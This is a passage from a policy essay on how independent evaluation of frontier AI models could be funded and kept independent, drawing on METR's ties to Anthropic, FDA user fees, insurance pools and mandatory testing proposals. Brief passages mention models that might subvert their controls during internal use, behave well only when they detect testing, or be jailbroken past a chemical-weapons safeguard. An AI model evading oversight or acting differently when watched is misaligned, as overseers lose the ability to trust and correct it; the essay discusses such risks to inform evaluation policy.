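Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI companies' employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges also argues that the rules for accountants would probably force METR to step aside, and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has. Curi reports similar complaints, including that a lead investigator of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR says he joined after the investigation ended. People in the field reply that the field has always been small, and that those who have built frontier models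 are well placed to test them.

The criticism of METR's ties is fair, but it is hard to reconcile with METR's published record, which includes its February review and *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The latter agreed that the risk from the models of mid-July was low but said it was plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Gujarat's auditors rarely reported anything so awkward for their clients. Gyges's point about authority is stronger. Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but banks, unlike Anthropic, can't ask their examiners to leave.

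### Purchasing conditions

The nearest equivalent to a strict coverage rule would be a large buyer refusing to pay for any model whose developer had not given independent evaluators access to it. Governments are the obvious candidates because they are accountable for harm to people who did not buy the model.

The condition works only if the buyer spends enough. If a developer keeps 40 cents of each dollar of sales, a customer would have to threaten to withhold $50 million of purchases a year to make a $20 million annual evaluation worth funding. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their products to American federal agencies for $1. At that price the government had almost no revenue to withhold, although the companies presumably valued having it as a customer.

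When a government attaches conditions to its purchases, officials choose those conditions. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to require in their contracts that language models be truthful and ideologically neutral. Congress had its own reasons for ordering Medicare to pay for computer-aided detection (CAD), and conditions on AI purchases could likewise reflect what officials want to be seen demanding.

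### Insurance that requires audits

Insurers have improved safety in medicine before. In the 1980s some American malpractice insurers charged anaesthetists less if they monitored patients' oxygen levels during surgery, and deaths under anaesthesia fell, though other changes contributed. The insurers knew from past claims what went wrong and how much it cost.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched in 2025, wrote a standard for AI agents, arranges audits against it, and offers insurance to companies that pass. The standard mainly covers problems a business customer would notice, such as leaked data or an agent that gives customers false information. The scheme may work well for those risks, because claims will be frequent enough for insurers to learn from them.

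Insurance works less well for catastrophes because every policy limits what the insurer can lose. If the developer in the earlier example had $50 million of cover, halving the chance of the $10 billion accident would save its insurer an expected $250,000, so the insurer would not ask for a $20 million test. The insurer would also have no past claims to use in setting the price.

American nuclear operators must buy $500 million of private insurance for each site, and if an accident costs more, every reactor owner in the country has to contribute. Each owner therefore has a reason to care how the others run their plants. A similar pool for frontier AI developers would give them a reason to want their rivals tested, but it would require legislation and an estimate of the worst-case cost, which nobody can yet make with much confidence.

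### Fees paid to a regulator

The FDA has charged companies for drug reviews since the 1990s and for device reviews since the early 2000s. In fiscal 2026 the standard fee was $26,067 for a 510(k), $173,782 for a De Novo request and $579,272 for a high-risk device, with discounts for small companies. The fee for a drug application with clinical data was about $4.7 million. Fees pay for roughly two-thirds of the agency's work on drug reviews. Companies still have to fund the trials themselves.

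Fees made drug reviews faster. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and his colleagues found in 2003 that the gain came from extra staff and that the source of the money made little difference. A tax-funded regulator with the same staff should have been about as quick.

But drug companies got review deadlines in return for the fees they pay the FDA. The agency negotiates those deadlines with them before Congress renews the fees every five years. In 2008 Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to be withdrawn later for safety reasons. FDA staff disputed the data, and other researchers found no overall rise in safety withdrawals after the fees began. If the fees did any harm, it was through the deadlines.

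The FDA can risk offending any one company because it regulates thousands of others and none of them can switch to another regulator. American banking shows the danger of letting companies choose. The Office of Thrift Supervision depended on fees from the savings institutions it supervised, and lenders could move to it from other regulators. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, did so in 2007, shortly before it nearly collapsed and was sold. Congress abolished the office after the financial crisis.

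A fee-funded AI regulator would fall uncomfortably between the two. If six developers shared a budget of $100 million equally and one moved its training abroad, the regulator would lose nearly $17 million, a sixth of its income. Congress could reduce this risk by fixing the levy in law and letting the regulator keep a reserve. It could also keep review deadlines out of the fee agreement.

### A pooled fund with assigned evaluators

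Anthropic prefers pooled money, which is closer to the reform that worked in Gujarat, where a central fund paid auditors the factories had not chosen. In October 2023, four developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, joined several philanthropists to set up a small pooled fund, the AI Safety Fund, with a little over $10 million. It makes grants to researchers but does not assign anyone to inspect companies.

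Random assignment needs a pool of evaluators, but only a handful of organisations may have the skills. Several of them already have staff, tools or contracts tied to particular developers. A developer also has a legitimate interest in who enters its offices, since a stolen model could be extremely dangerous. The fund could let it object to individuals on security grounds but require it to give reasons, so that it could not use security as a pretext for excluding strict evaluators.

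The other half of Gujarat's reform, having someone repeat a share of the measurements, would be harder to copy in AI evaluation. Engineers who sample the same chimney in the same week should get similar readings, but two teams looking for deception in the same model might honestly disagree. Paying the first team for matching the second would push both towards the most conventional tests. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, listed access and repeatable tests among the things evaluators need.

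Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that the developer state specific safety claims, and that the evaluator try to verify or disprove each one and publish the result. Apollo's work at OpenAI follows this pattern. One of the claims is that models have not tried to subvert their controls during internal use. A second team could check a claim like that from the same logs, and a fund could start with such claims.

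Contributions would have to be compulsory, because a developer that did not contribute would still benefit if the public came to trust AI more, much as companies whose products share a billing code benefit from a competitor's trial.

### Staged release tied to evidence

Developers have sometimes released models in stages, which resembles conditional coverage. In 2019 OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four steps over nine months, from the smallest version to the largest, while it and others looked for misuse. OpenAI alone decided when to release each larger version.

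Today, developers usually write their own thresholds. A company promises stronger safeguards once a model can do certain dangerous things, and then judges whether the model can do them. METR's disagreement with Anthropic over the early-warning threshold shows the weakness of this arrangement. An outsider may publish doubts about the developer's judgment months later, when newer models are already in use.

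Medicare's record with CED suggests that a stricter scheme would need to block the next stage by default until someone approves the evidence. The stages would also have to cover internal use. Otherwise a company could follow every release rule and still use an untested model in-house, perhaps to help build the next one.

### Prizes

Parikh and Helmchen describe a prize for a medical developer that meets a payer's published requirements. AI has a similar prize, but it goes to whoever breaks the product. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to get past a new safeguard against questions about chemical weapons. It paid about $55,000 in total to four participants who got through every stage, one of whom used a single method throughout.

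Prizes are cheap, and they reward people whom no company would have thought to hire. They suit faults that are easy to recognise. If nobody finds a fault, that is only weak evidence that none exists, since the best attackers may not have entered. The developer also decides what entrants can test. A government could offer larger prizes for better evaluation methods, such as a reliable way to tell whether a model behaves well only because it has detected that it is being tested. But a prize needs a published standard for winning, and nobody has agreed on one for the risks that worry Cotra most.

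### Mandatory testing and the charge of capture

Every instrument so far either depends on the developer's consent or needs a law to make it binding. Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", from the end of November 2026, set out what such a law might contain. Frontier developers would have to assess their models' risks, accept outside testing and admit evaluators into their offices. The government could block dangerous training. A developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. White's letter describes this wait as a speed limit.

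David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's "AI leaders beg" (December 2026). The phrase usually means that a regulator has come to serve the industry it regulates, but here the suspicion is that a leading company wants rules its rivals will find harder to meet. Anthropic already has evaluators on site. A testing programme that cost $50 million a year would take 0.1 percent of the revenue of a developer with $50 billion in annual sales, and 5 percent for one with $1 billion.

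The medical record gives some support to the suspicion that strict evaluation rules limit competition, since stricter evidence rules left American heart doctors with fewer stents to choose from than European doctors had. But Grennan and Town estimated that rules of about that strictness were worth having, so a rule that reduces competition isn't necessarily bad. Device makers that lobbied over evidence requirements, such as AdvaMed's members, mostly asked for looser ones. An AI company that asks for the power to stop its own training is making a different request, though it may also expect to pass the evaluation.

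The principles leave important details open. Exempting small developers until their models reached a certain capability would answer part of Sacks's objection. But if a law let each company pick its evaluator and redact the results, it would deserve the label no matter who proposed it.

The current alternative is no more independent of industry. Curi reports that the White House prefers developers to police themselves, and quotes an official saying that the companies know the most about AI. Under that approach, the developer chooses the tester and decides what the tester sees, as Gujarat's factories did. Henry Papadatos, who directs the safety group SaferAI, told Curi that the companies' voluntary steps were good but depended only on goodwill.

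The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for serious risks. A voluntary code for meeting that duty asks developers to use outside evaluators, with exceptions, but the developer still arranges and pays for the evaluation.

An American law could also settle the dispute over redactions. Drug and device makers give the FDA their full trial data and manufacturing secrets, and federal law forbids the agency's staff from revealing the secrets. If a regulator had similar access to METR's unredacted report under the same secrecy rule, officials could check the evidence while Anthropic kept its methods from competitors.
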